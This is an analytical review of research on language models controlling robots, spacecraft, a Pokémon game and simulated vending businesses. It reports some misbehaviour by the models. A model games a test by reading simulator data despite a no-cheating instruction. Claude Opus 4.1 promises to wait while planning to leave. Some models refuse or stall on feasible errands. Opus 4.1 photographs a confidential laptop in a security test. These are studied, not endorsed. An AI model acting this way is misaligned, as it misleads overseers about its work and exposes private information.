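The humanoid was the hardest robot to control. No model got it to stand from a collapsed position, though balancing from an upright start improved between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7. Under direct control, Opus 4.6 could keep the quadruped balanced but could not make it stand up. With Python controllers, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. But when the starting positions included the robot lying on its back, Opus 4.6 did not get it up in any trial.

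On the toy problems, newer models outperformed older ones mostly on retries. Models did about equally poorly on their first attempts at the pendulum and TwinFlipper, and the main exception was Mythos Preview on the pendulum. Newer models gained more from seeing how an attempt had failed, and they changed their approach.

The researchers tested the arm on 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, with five runs of each. The tasks came from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation problems. The model outputs seven numbers that specify how the gripper should move, then receives new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent. The best model, Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 runs.

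Most attempts failed after some progress. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4 or 4.1. It also touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but completed fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and adjustments.

### A compass reading and a cursor

In the navigation tests, a motor policy handled the quadruped's gait. The model sent it speeds for walking forward, stepping sideways and turning, and periodically received a picture from the forward camera. The eleven tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, returning to the start after all the markers had vanished, and noticing that something was distorting the commands. Models could complete the simple tasks but consistently failed at those that required them to keep track of their position for a long time or plan a whole route in advance.

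The researchers then added information to the status update. A line of text giving the robot's compass heading in degrees helped most, and raised the score of every configuration they tested. A crosshair in the centre of the picture and a coloured depth overlay made little difference, though the overlay slightly hurt the stronger models. Replacing the forward view with one from behind and above the robot lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points out of 100, but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7.

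The arm had a similar aid, a small red X that the model could move around the gripper camera's picture. The model could request the name of the object under the X and the distance to it. In 50 runs per condition on a set of ten tasks, this aid raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent (from 3 successes to 16), an increase too large to attribute to chance. Depth maps and pictures with labelled outlines, which contain much of the same information, had almost no effect.

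Poor vision is only part of the explanation. When written descriptions from Gemini 3.1 replaced the images, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models evidently got information from the images that the descriptions left out. They lacked a precise direction or distance, which a number supplied. A simulator has the robot's true heading available, but a real robot has to measure it, and less accurate measurements would reduce the benefit of supplying it.

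### An earlier case: steering a spacecraft by telemetry

The same remedy had worked two years earlier with a much weaker model. Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators*, entered GPT-3.5 in a contest set in the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. The model had to steer one craft as close as possible to another. Each status update gave the time, the fuel, and the position and velocity of both craft, and the model answered with a throttle setting for each of three axes.

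The positions were numbers around 750,000 metres, and the model was bad at subtracting them. Sometimes it skipped the calculation altogether. So the harness did the arithmetic and put the answer in the message. In the paper's sample update, the pursuer is at (750,044.3, −18,124.4, 1.0) and the evader at (749,797.9, −17,108.9, 0.0), which gives:

evader − pursuer = (−246.4, 1,015.5, −1.0)

distance = √(246.4² + 1,015.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 1,045 m

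direction = (−246.4, 1,015.5, −1.0) ÷ 1,045 ≈ (−0.24, 0.97, 0.00)

With the direction stated, the model accelerated the right way much more often. The agent finished second in the contest.

The Kerbal runs also show self-conditioning. If the model's first reply lacked a valid function call, later replies tended to lack one too. To prevent this, the researchers wrote the first reply by hand, but the model then kept copying the action in that reply, flying straight at the evader when it should have changed course. They had to add more handwritten replies at set points in the flight.

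A different prompt, with one worked example and an instruction to reason step by step, worked better still. The example showed how to use the craft's drift to choose a throttle that would cancel it. In a scenario where the evader flees at full thrust, the average closest approach fell from 328 metres to 22. The example also supplied a good steering rule, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

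Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025), in *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, repeated the work with LLaMA 3, an open model small enough to run on their own computer. Their harness labelled each update HUMAN and worded it as a question about the best throttle, although no person was asking. After further training on recorded flights, the model took about 3.3 to 3.5 seconds per reply, or 0.3 Hz, which is within the range that Anthropic later measured for legged robots. The game was not paused while the model replied, and the delay made the spacecraft's movements clumsy. The delay matters less for a spacecraft than for a legged robot because a spacecraft coasts between commands.

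In the best results for the two versions with the most training flights, the craft was still moving at 18 and 27 metres per second at its closest approach. At those speeds it would travel 60 to 94 metres during one reply, several times the 12 to 14 metres by which it missed. On average, these versions came closer than the short rule-based program whose flights they had learned from (about 30 metres against 36). But the program scored better on the contest's formula, which also counts speed, fuel and time. Its best score was 64 and the best LLaMA score was 184, where lower is better.

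### Longer reasoning and shorter memory

Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved GPT-3.5's flying, but more reasoning seldom helped current models control robots in Berman and colleagues' tests. Newer models did somewhat worse on the toy problems with a larger reasoning budget, and a larger budget made no major difference for Claude models controlling the arm. Opus 4.6's navigation score stayed between 37.8 and 40.4 with no reasoning, with a fixed budget, and at the highest adaptive setting. Adaptive settings let the model choose how much to reason. Almost every model that supports them got its worst navigation score at the lowest one.

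The two clear exceptions were GPT-5.4, which benefited from more reasoning in the locomotion tests, and Mythos Preview, whose navigation score rose from 40.2 at the lowest adaptive setting to 54.1 at the highest. The researchers suspect that long deliberation gets in the way of quick, reactive control. The legged robots' simulator paused while the model reasoned, which should have favoured reasoning. On a real robot, the benefit of reasoning would have to outweigh the delay.

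The researchers next tested the context policy in the arm tasks by removing most of the record while the model worked, keeping only the first 10 turns and the latest 12, or the first 10 and the latest 6. They kept the opening turns because models that lost the first turn forgot basic conventions and went into loops. Each condition had 200 runs. Only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse, and some weaker models improved.

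Berman and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the last few steps. In their view, Opus 4.6 was still learning useful habits from the earlier record, Mythos Preview did not need to, and the old material confused the weaker models. The task may explain much of the result. A fresh picture of the kitchen shows where the plate and the gripper are now, and the best next movement hardly depends on how they got there. Also, if a model rarely succeeds, its success rate cannot fall much. The delivery robot waiting outside room 214 is different, because no single reading shows how often it has already waited.

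In another test, the model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to list every movement before the robot set off, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and Opus models improved over several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished, even after twenty practice runs. They had apparently learned a particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan one.

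### Supervising a policy that is usually right

Many designs place a slow planner above a fast motor policy. Berman and colleagues tested how well chat models work as the planner. They paired each chat model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that proposed each movement of the arm. The chat model could accept, change or replace each proposal.

Having a chat model supervise MolmoAct raised success far above direct control for every chat model. However, on the 40 familiar LIBERO tasks, every pairing did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone, because the supervisor interfered with a policy that was already good. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse on these tasks than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often. Those two models passed on MolmoAct's proposals unchanged more often than any others.

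Following advice closely makes sense only if the advice is good, so the researchers built three new tasks that MolmoAct failed in every trial on its own. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4 still followed its advice fairly closely. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less, which suggests that they could tell when MolmoAct was failing, though they usually could not fix the problem. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a considerable share of the tasks.

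The gain is real but modest. MolmoAct scored zero on these tasks, so any success counted as an improvement, and each model had only 36 trials. A practical system would also need a way to tell in advance whether a task was familiar, in which case the supervisor should rarely intervene, or new, in which case its corrections are useful.

### The trash can and the glass door

The researchers could run only a few informal trials with the physical Go2, which are useful mainly for showing how the failures happened. In one, Opus 4.6 was steering the robot through an office using the crosshair on its camera image. The model wrote in its reasoning that a small trash can was to the left of the crosshair, so the way was clear. The can was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the run.

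The crosshair marks a single line of sight, but the robot's body extends on both sides of it, so an object to the left of the crosshair can still be in the way. In the same trials, the crosshair also helped the model notice that a hallway was drifting left and correct the robot's heading. Nothing in the picture indicated that the crosshair was good for aiming but bad for judging clearance.

Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, was supposed to find a table marked with an X. It detected the table's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a loop of the office corridors. Some missed a turn, and others turned too far and went back the way they had come.

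### Writing the program instead of driving

A model can take minutes to write software for a robot, and the arm doesn't move in the meantime. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, took this approach with an unmodified Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for tasks such as programming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script for a whole task, ran it in simulation, read the result and revised the script until it worked or the model gave up.

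On 120 LIBERO tasks, the model succeeded 84.9 per cent of the time. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 5.5 per cent for direct control, because Tsui and colleagues gave the model the exact positions of the objects and let it try again when a script failed, whereas Berman and colleagues gave it pictures. The model averaged between 2 and 10 tries per task, depending on the type of task. Tsui and colleagues first allowed ten tries, which gave 70.6 per cent, and then reran only the failed tasks without a limit, so part of the increase may come simply from running those tasks again.

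In one task, the model used its retries to diagnose and correct a failed grasp. The arm had to put a black bowl on a cabinet, but the bowl wasn't rising with the gripper. The model compared coordinates from before and after the approach and found that the gripper had pushed the bowl aside. It wrote another script to check the finger positions, then brought the gripper straight down from above. It got the bowl onto the cabinet after five attempts.

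The method failed when tasks required millimetre precision. In a second set of tasks, the model never inserted a peg in a hole. In a third set, it took shortcuts although the prompt included an instruction not to cheat: one script read the simulator's internal data, and another searched exhaustively through possible final positions. The researchers counted both as failures. In a real kitchen, someone would also have to put the bowl back after each failed attempt.

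Anthropic found a similar gap between programming a robot and steering it in tests on a physical Go2. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Opus 4.7 connected to the robot's sensors and wrote software for it, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved commands. The model took less than 10 minutes to complete four tasks that had taken a team of employees 181 minutes with an earlier Claude's help. But it could not get the robot to nudge a beach ball back to the starting point, which requires watching where the ball rolls and adjusting the next push. People using a hand controller had managed this after some practice.

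### Isola's argument, and tests of newer models

In the short essay *Robot-Use Agents*, dated 7 September, Isola (2026) argues that language models may soon use robots as they now use web search or a calculator. Isola sees the usual objections to this (that the models are too slow, weak at spatial reasoning and limited in physical understanding) "starting to melt away" with newer models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

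His main point is that the ability could spread quickly. Most robots now run software made for one type of machine, and each new type takes deliberate work. A chat model runs in a data centre and isn't specific to any body, so a robot with an internet connection might need only a software update that gives the model access to its sensors and motors. Many machines could then gain some intelligence at once, even if none performed as well as a purpose-built system.

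Isola accepts that they would perform much worse for now. He also lists as drawbacks the delay between commands, doubtful reliability where safety matters, and the risk that someone hacks the connection. He suspects that the delay and unreliability can be overcome, but his only evidence is recent demonstrations.

Anthropic's July results support part of this. Walking policies are already available for most commercial four-legged robots, so a chat model can use these robots without making 83 decisions a second. It does need to know where the robot is and what is in front of it, and the July models were weak at both. Whether Isola is right about the near future depends largely on whether newer models have improved at these tasks.

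The demonstrations he cites include Robocurve's test of Astra on robotic manipulation, though he gives no figures from it. Published results for Fable come from Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, in which models wrote software for a small drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs, split the work into five parts and compared the models' solution to each part with one its staff had written with the help of coding agents.

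Claude Fable 5 performed best of the 15 models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Sol. In its best simulated runs, it matched or beat the staff's solution on four of the five parts, and on average it did so on three. On the real drone, it detected and followed the person better than the staff's version did. It failed at turning video of the office into a three-dimensional model. Errors in that model carried over into locating the drone and planning its route, and it flew the drone at a wall that its map showed as a doorway.

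## Butter-Bench and the office robot that could not charge

A year before the drone tests, Andon Labs tested chat models on a simpler machine, a wheeled robot that ran errands in an office. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the planner without a motor policy, so they chose a robot that hardly needs one. The TurtleBot 4 has a camera, a laser scanner, and software that maps its surroundings, plans routes and avoids obstacles. It has no arms, only a tray for people to put things on.

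The language model runs in a ReAct-style loop and picks one tool on each turn. It can drive a given distance, turn by a given angle, wait, dock with the charger or leave it, check the battery, take a photo, view the map, go to a point on the map, and exchange messages with staff on Slack, a workplace chat program. Each movement returns a picture and a marked-up map from both the start and the end, plus a picture for each second in motion. Andon Labs adapted the harness from the one it built for its shop agents.

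In the standing instructions, the researchers named the robot Andon-E, made it the office manager, and told it to ask the busy staff questions only when a task required it. Six models each attempted six tasks, five times per task. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the office layout beforehand.

| Task | What counted as success | Model runs passed, of 30 | Best result, of 5 | People |
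|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Reach the exit and move close to the delivered boxes | 19 | 5 (three models) | 100% |
| Infer | Name the bag most likely to hold butter | 13 | 4 (Grok 4) | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the user has left the desk, then ask or keep looking | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the user has taken the butter, or promise to | 3 | 1 (three models) | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 6 | 3 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 100% |
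| Whole delivery | Collect the butter, deliver it and dock again within 15 minutes | 8 | 2 (four models) | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 40 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37, GPT-5 with 30, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with 27, Grok 4 with 23 and Llama 4 Maverick with 7. People averaged 95 per cent. The gap between people and models is large enough to trust, but differences between models on a single task are not, because one run changes a model's score on that task by 20 percentage points. For example, Grok 4 failed every run of the waiting task but twice completed the whole delivery, which requires a confirmed pickup at both ends.

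Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five planning runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, through walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner and came within range.

### An empty chair and a six-second wait

In the absence task, the user asked for the butter but was no longer at the desk shown on the map. No model noticed this in any run, while human operators with the same pictures noticed every time. The map and navigation software showed only that the robot had reached the right place, so the only sign that the user had left was a picture with nobody in it. In Anthropic's later tests, chat models steered much better with a stated heading than with extra marks on a picture. A line such as "person at desk: no" might have helped here too, but Andon Labs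 did not try it.

The waiting task failed in a different way. Grok 4 announced at 03:00:36 that it had delivered the butter, and it called the docking tool at 03:00:42. Since the robot can't unload its own tray, the butter would normally have left with it. Grok 4 hardly waited, unlike the invented robot outside room 214, which could have waited all afternoon. The user had asked it to deliver the butter and head back to charge, and it followed that request almost exactly.

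One of the three successes is doubtful. Claude Opus 4.1 told the user it would leave once he had taken the butter, and it called the waiting tool. But in its reasoning, it planned to wait "a brief moment" and then go. The run passed because the promise alone was enough.

The paper is inconsistent about how well people did at the waiting task. Its results table gives 67 per cent, its section on limitations gives 50 per cent for "confirmation-dependent tasks", and its conclusion gives 100 per cent for social tasks. The overall human average of 95 per cent is based on the 67. Using 50 instead would lower the average to about 92, so the main comparison still holds. But if the human operators failed a third or half of the time, the task was probably unclear about what the robot should wait for, and this lack of clarity probably also contributed to the models' score of 10 per cent.

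Some failures look like habits from chat. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 asked so many clarifying questions, against its instructions, that it failed three of its five full deliveries. Llama 4 Maverick declined to fetch butter because it had no arms, although the system prompt explained the tray. Google trained ER 1.5 further for robots, but it did worse than the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't improve practical judgement. They also note that ER 1.5 may derive from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which case the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of model size.

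Claude Opus 4.1 failed one run of the butter-bag task while trying to get a better view of the bag, which it had already identified correctly. It turned the robot 45 degrees right, concluded that it had overshot, and turned 90 degrees left twice. The robot then faced 135 degrees to the left of its original heading, and the model gave up, writing "I'm lost!" This scores the same as naming the wrong bag, though an owner would usually prefer a robot that says it doesn't know.

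### Models from 2026

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so Butter-Bench's scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The nearest recent comparison is AA-Robotics-Sim, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2026. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, nine models wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. The models still struggled to handle objects. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

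These scores can't be compared with Butter-Bench's because the models had five practice runs per task, wrote programs instead of choosing one action at a time, and received partial credit. The tasks Laurente-Ticong describes also test movement and handling, so they don't show whether a current model would notice an empty chair or wait for someone to take the butter. Speed has improved less than steering. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, an article on the first GPT-6 model, reports that Astra briefly led a ranking of robot-control models, ahead of specialised ones, but still paused for seconds before each movement.

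### The stairs

During testing, a model drove the robot down a flight of stairs. Nobody had told the model what kind of body it was controlling, and it evidently did not infer from its driving and turning tools that the robot had wheels. After the researchers added this fact to the prompt, the model began to avoid stairs.

One sentence fixed the problem because the robot is simple. A designer can't list every limit of a more complicated machine, so Sharrock and colleagues argue that models need to learn the limits of their own bodies. Other researchers have since tested whether a model can recognise its body from sensor readings.

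Knowing about the wheels wasn't always enough. In another case, the model was trying to warn staff about some stairs. It moved closer to photograph them, misjudged the small movement, and drove off the edge. It also often failed to tell stairs from ramps, and describing the robot's body to it would not correct that.

### Twenty-five attempts to dock

The strangest output came early in the benchmark's development. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot when the charging dock malfunctioned and the battery was running down. Each round began with the same message, "Task: redock", followed by a request to work step by step with the available tools.

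On the first turn, the model reported that the robot was off the dock, an attempt to dock had timed out, and the battery was at 19 per cent and not charging. It suggested that the robot's sensors might not be detecting the dock. It recommended another attempt and, if that failed, having someone move the robot closer. Then it asked whether to try again.

The reply was "Task: redock", which neither answered yes or no nor mentioned whether anyone had looked at the dock. The model reported a second timeout and more detailed readings of 19 per cent, 14.11 volts and −0.91 amperes. This time it recommended that a person check for obstacles and make sure the dock had power, and it asked whether to try again afterwards. This was good advice, since the dock was at fault and the robot had no tool for repairing it.

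The published trace then skips to an output the model labelled loop 21. The readings are unchanged, but the model now writes a parody of a computer crash instead of a sober report.

| Output | Form | What the model attached to the 19 per cent reading | Request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Report | "Not charging" | Asks whether to try again |
| Second | Report | "Not charging" | Asks whether to try again once someone has checked the dock |
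| Loop 21 | Crash log | "memory_corruption" | A robot exorcism |
| Loop 22 | Philosophical crisis | "philosophical_uncertainty" | A robot therapist |
| Loop 23 | Therapy notes | "emotional_baggage" | A "robopsychiatrist" |
| Loop 24 | Stage play | "The Eternal Optimist" | A theatre critic or a system administrator |
| Loop 25 | Musical | A line of song about being stuck at 19 | A stage manager or a reboot |

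Loop 21 contains the announcement that the system "HAS ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS". The therapy notes include a diagnosis of "docking anxiety" and a statement that insurance does not cover infinite loops. The musical sets the failed attempts to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats* and ends with invented reviews.

One interpretation is that the model kept asking questions as if it were in a chat, but the program receiving them could not answer. A person might have replied that the plug had come out. Here, each question ended the attempt, and the harness started the next one with the same text. Every published output ends by asking for someone outside the loop, and a system administrator or a reboot might have helped.

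The trace doesn't prove this reading. *Stressed out LLM powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the researchers repeating the instruction themselves. If so, a person was present and didn't answer, but the model's input would have been the same.

The trace omits the turns between the second report and loop 21, when the style changed. It also shows only the messages, not the tool calls behind them, so a reader can't tell whether the model was still trying to dock by loop 25 or only writing about it. The constant readings add to this doubt. A robot drawing 0.91 amperes should lose charge, so a voltage that stays the same to two decimal places over 25 attempts suggests that the sensor data had stopped refreshing or that the model was copying the numbers from its earlier text.

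### Why a status report might turn into a musical

Much of the content imitates familiar genres. Loop 21 quotes the computer HAL from the film *2001*, loop 24 compares the robot's situation to *Groundhog Day*, and fake error messages are an old programmers' joke. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and internet humour has plenty of material about robots that break down, and it can use that material even when no battery is failing. Butter-Bench takes its name from a scene in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a robot learns, with horror, that its purpose is to pass butter. When the researchers tested the prompt "pass the butter", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with the cartoon robot's lines, added that it was not that robot, and did not do the task.

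Imitation explains the jokes but not their timing, because the first two reports contain none. Self-conditioning could explain the timing. The harness probably kept earlier outputs in the context, since the loop numbers continue from one report to the next. Once one report contained a joke, the model would have had that joke in its context when it wrote the next report. The later outputs all have a numbered title, the list of readings and a line for technical support, and only the theme changes.

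The faulty connection to the text adventure *9:05* is a rough comparison. In that case, the harness gave the model only the latest result and the model's own notes, which shrank to almost nothing instead of growing more theatrical. This is weak support because the models and tasks differ. A direct test would rerun the docking failure with the earlier outputs removed and check whether attempt 25 still produced a plain report. Sharrock and colleagues describe no such test, though controlled experiments on self-conditioning exist for other tasks.

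A language model computes only while it is producing text, so it has no spare time between turns to fill, and it could have ended each output after one line. Boredom therefore doesn't explain the musical, even though the result resembles what a capable person might do for amusement during a trivial job.

The remaining explanation is distress. Tom's Hardware calls the episode a nervous breakdown and suggests that the model seemed to know its fate. The text gives little support to the idea that the model feared losing power, since its titles and jokes are mostly about repetition and the battery reading never fell. The words for suffering appear in puns, which a model could produce whether or not it experienced anything. The trace can't rule out distress, but it is very weak evidence for it. Imitation combined with self-conditioning explains the published text well enough, and testing that explanation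 would take few resources.

Andon Labs could not recreate the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the same direction, using more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but it produced nothing like the monologue. One incident with one model does not show how often such outputs occur, but it gives designers a reason to count failed attempts and call a person after the third or fourth instead of repeating the same instruction.

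### Low health in Pokémon

Bad readings coincided with a milder change in a model's behavior in a video game. Joel Zhang, an engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a harness through which Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue* on a public video stream. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that the model finished the game with a good deal of technical support. It took more than 800 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*.

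*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici et al., 2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes "agent panic". When the model's Pokémon team ran low on health or power points (the number of times it could still use its moves), the model's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape from the dungeon, and its play got worse at the same time. In some stretches it stopped using its pathfinder, a tool in which a second copy of Gemini works out routes. Viewers of the stream learned to recognise these episodes.

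The harness read the game state directly from the console's memory and passed it to the model as text, along with a screenshot. Comanici and colleagues' diagram of the system lists the inventory and the party among the things the harness kept in the model's context. The model therefore received low health as an exact reading and did not have to interpret a picture. The report doesn't give the wording of the health text, so it is unclear whether low values came with a warning.

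The context policy may have prolonged the episodes. The harness stored the model's actions, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. It also kept a list of goals. Comanici and colleagues use the term "context poisoning" for false beliefs that enter the goals and summaries, where they can take a very long time to remove. In one case, the model spent many hours looking for a tea that exists only in a later remake of the game. An urgent note about healing could also have remained after the danger had passed, though the report doesn't make that connection.

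The evidence for panic is an impression from watching the game. Comanici and colleagues do not report how many episodes occurred or compare how often the model used its pathfinder at high and low health. Low health is also most likely deep inside a dungeon, where the game is hard anyway, so the dungeon's difficulty may explain some of the decline, rather than the health reading.

The word "panic" also suggests a fear of low health that other parts of the run don't support. At times the model planned to let its whole team faint, an outcome it urgently tried to avoid elsewhere, because the game then returns the player to a healing centre, though it takes half their money.

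Unlike the docking robot, the game character usually had some action left that would help. It once got stuck on a sloping road because the harness pressed buttons too slowly to move it off its square. The model tried different escapes for four hours before finding a move that flies the player to another town. Comanici and colleagues mention no crash logs or songs from those four hours. The docking robot had no equivalent move, and when it took its best available action, asking a person to look at the dock, it got no response.

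### Bargaining with a low battery

The docking failure prompted Andon Labs to test whether a low battery could weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers let the battery run down, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information. The information was in a document about staff the company was letting go, on an open laptop at an empty desk.

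Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the laptop and described the screen as showing an email inbox. Sharrock and colleagues think it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to read out or share any text from the screen, but when a member of staff offered to come and close the laptop, it gave him the exact position of the desk. The researchers count this as a security weakness too, although helping a colleague to close an exposed laptop is reasonable if he is who he says he is.

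The paper prints one exchange for each of the two models and doesn't state how many runs there were. It reports no comparison with a fully charged robot, which would be needed to show whether the battery mattered. In both printed exchanges, the request is only to go to a colleague's desk and describe what is there, with no mention of the charger or the bargain. GPT-5 ended its last message by saying it would wait two minutes and then go to the dock to recharge, even though it was supposed to believe the charger was broken.

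## Language models running a shop

Andon Labs' shop agents run a vending machine. No single step of the job is hard. The model orders drinks and snacks, arranges for them to be put in the machine, sets prices, collects the money, and repeats all this for months.

A shop's final balance may not show why it lost money. The model may be wrong about the shop, for example if it treats an order as delivered while the goods are still on a truck. It may be wrong about itself, for example if it offers to carry goods although it has no hands. Or it may know what an item costs and sell it for less. Calling the first two errors "false beliefs" is shorthand for saying that the model's outputs and actions rest on false assumptions. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of vending businesses, also warns that end results alone reveal little about why agents fail.

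### A vending machine in a simulator

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The model pays $2 a day for the machine. Every morning, the harness reports what customers bought and whether new email has arrived. The model can search the web, use email, and check its balance and storeroom, but it can't operate the machine itself. Instead, it sends written instructions to a second model, the sub-agent, which can stock the slots, collect cash, set prices and count what is left.

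The simulated clock moves only when the model acts. Each tool call advances it by 5, 25 or 75 minutes, or by five hours, depending on the tool, and a command called `wait_for_next_day` skips to the next morning. A slow reply does no harm here, though it would on a moving robot. To buy stock, the model finds a wholesaler and emails an order. GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's reply overnight, using real information about the company, and the goods arrive a few days later. Sales depend on price, weekday, season, weather, product variety and some random noise.

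The context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens. To keep older information, the model can store notes in a scratchpad and two databases. If it replies without calling a tool, the harness sends "Continue on your mission by using your tools" in the user role. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

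| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |

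Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the stock and daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human player never noticed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. Only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500. The person played once, for five hours, so the results don't show how much human scores would vary.

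### Orders that had not arrived

Most breakdowns began when the model assumed that an order had arrived because its expected delivery date had come. The model got this date from the order confirmation, and that morning it would tell the sub-agent to stock the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, and the harness sends an email when a delivery comes in. Instead, the models looked for an explanation of the error. A line in the morning message such as "order 3: in transit" might have prevented many of these runs from failing, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this.

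In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet formed a second false belief, that the business was finished after ten days without sales. The actual limit was ten days without paying the fee. The model searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives, and declared the business closed. When it found that the $2 fee was still leaving the account, it emailed the FBI to report a cyber crime.

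The harness kept sending its standard reminder. The model replied that the business was dead, then produced a mock entry for a federal crime database, a notice attributed to the laws of physics and, at the end of the run, a blank message. The crime entry listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still "under attack", so by the model's own figures the business still had almost all its starting money.

The reminder to continue resembles the "Task: redock" message that Andon Labs' robot repeatedly received. Neither message confirmed or corrected what the model had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both the crime database and the docking musical, so the two cases are not independent evidence of how models generally behave.

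Other models failed differently after similar mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. The worst o3-mini run ended with about 1,300 messages in which the model wrote about moving to the next day instead of calling the tool that does so. GPT-3.5 also described actions instead of calling tools in the Kerbal spacecraft tests.

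In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, later begged for something to do, and then began to narrate its situation as a story about a listless agent. In the story, the agent opened an old email and saw from its date that the delivery had come after the failed attempt to stock the machine. The model then ordered another restocking and began selling again.

### Testing whether a full context window was the cause

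Backlund and Petersson considered whether the models broke down because their input grew too long. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token window filled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, and o3-mini for 34. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. The correlation between the two dates was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length can't be the whole explanation.

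The correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. Its average and worst scores are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. Without this model, the published figures for the other eight give a much higher correlation:

nine models: r = 0.167

eight models: r ≈ 0.81

Even 0.81 would not show that a full window causes a breakdown. Both dates are counted in simulated days, so a model that writes little each day tends to reach both late. The long delays are better evidence for Backlund and Petersson's conclusion. If the growing input were the cause, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have stopped selling while its window was filling, not seven weeks after it filled. Backlund and Petersson also varied the limit for GPT-4o mini, which did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000 but eventually declined even with the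 smaller window.

These tests examine the length of the input, not its content. Weeks after the context window stops growing, it can still consist largely of the model's own emails about fraud, so self-conditioning remains a possible cause. The note-taking tools gave little protection, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary into its scratchpad each day and never read one back.

### A real shop in Anthropic's office

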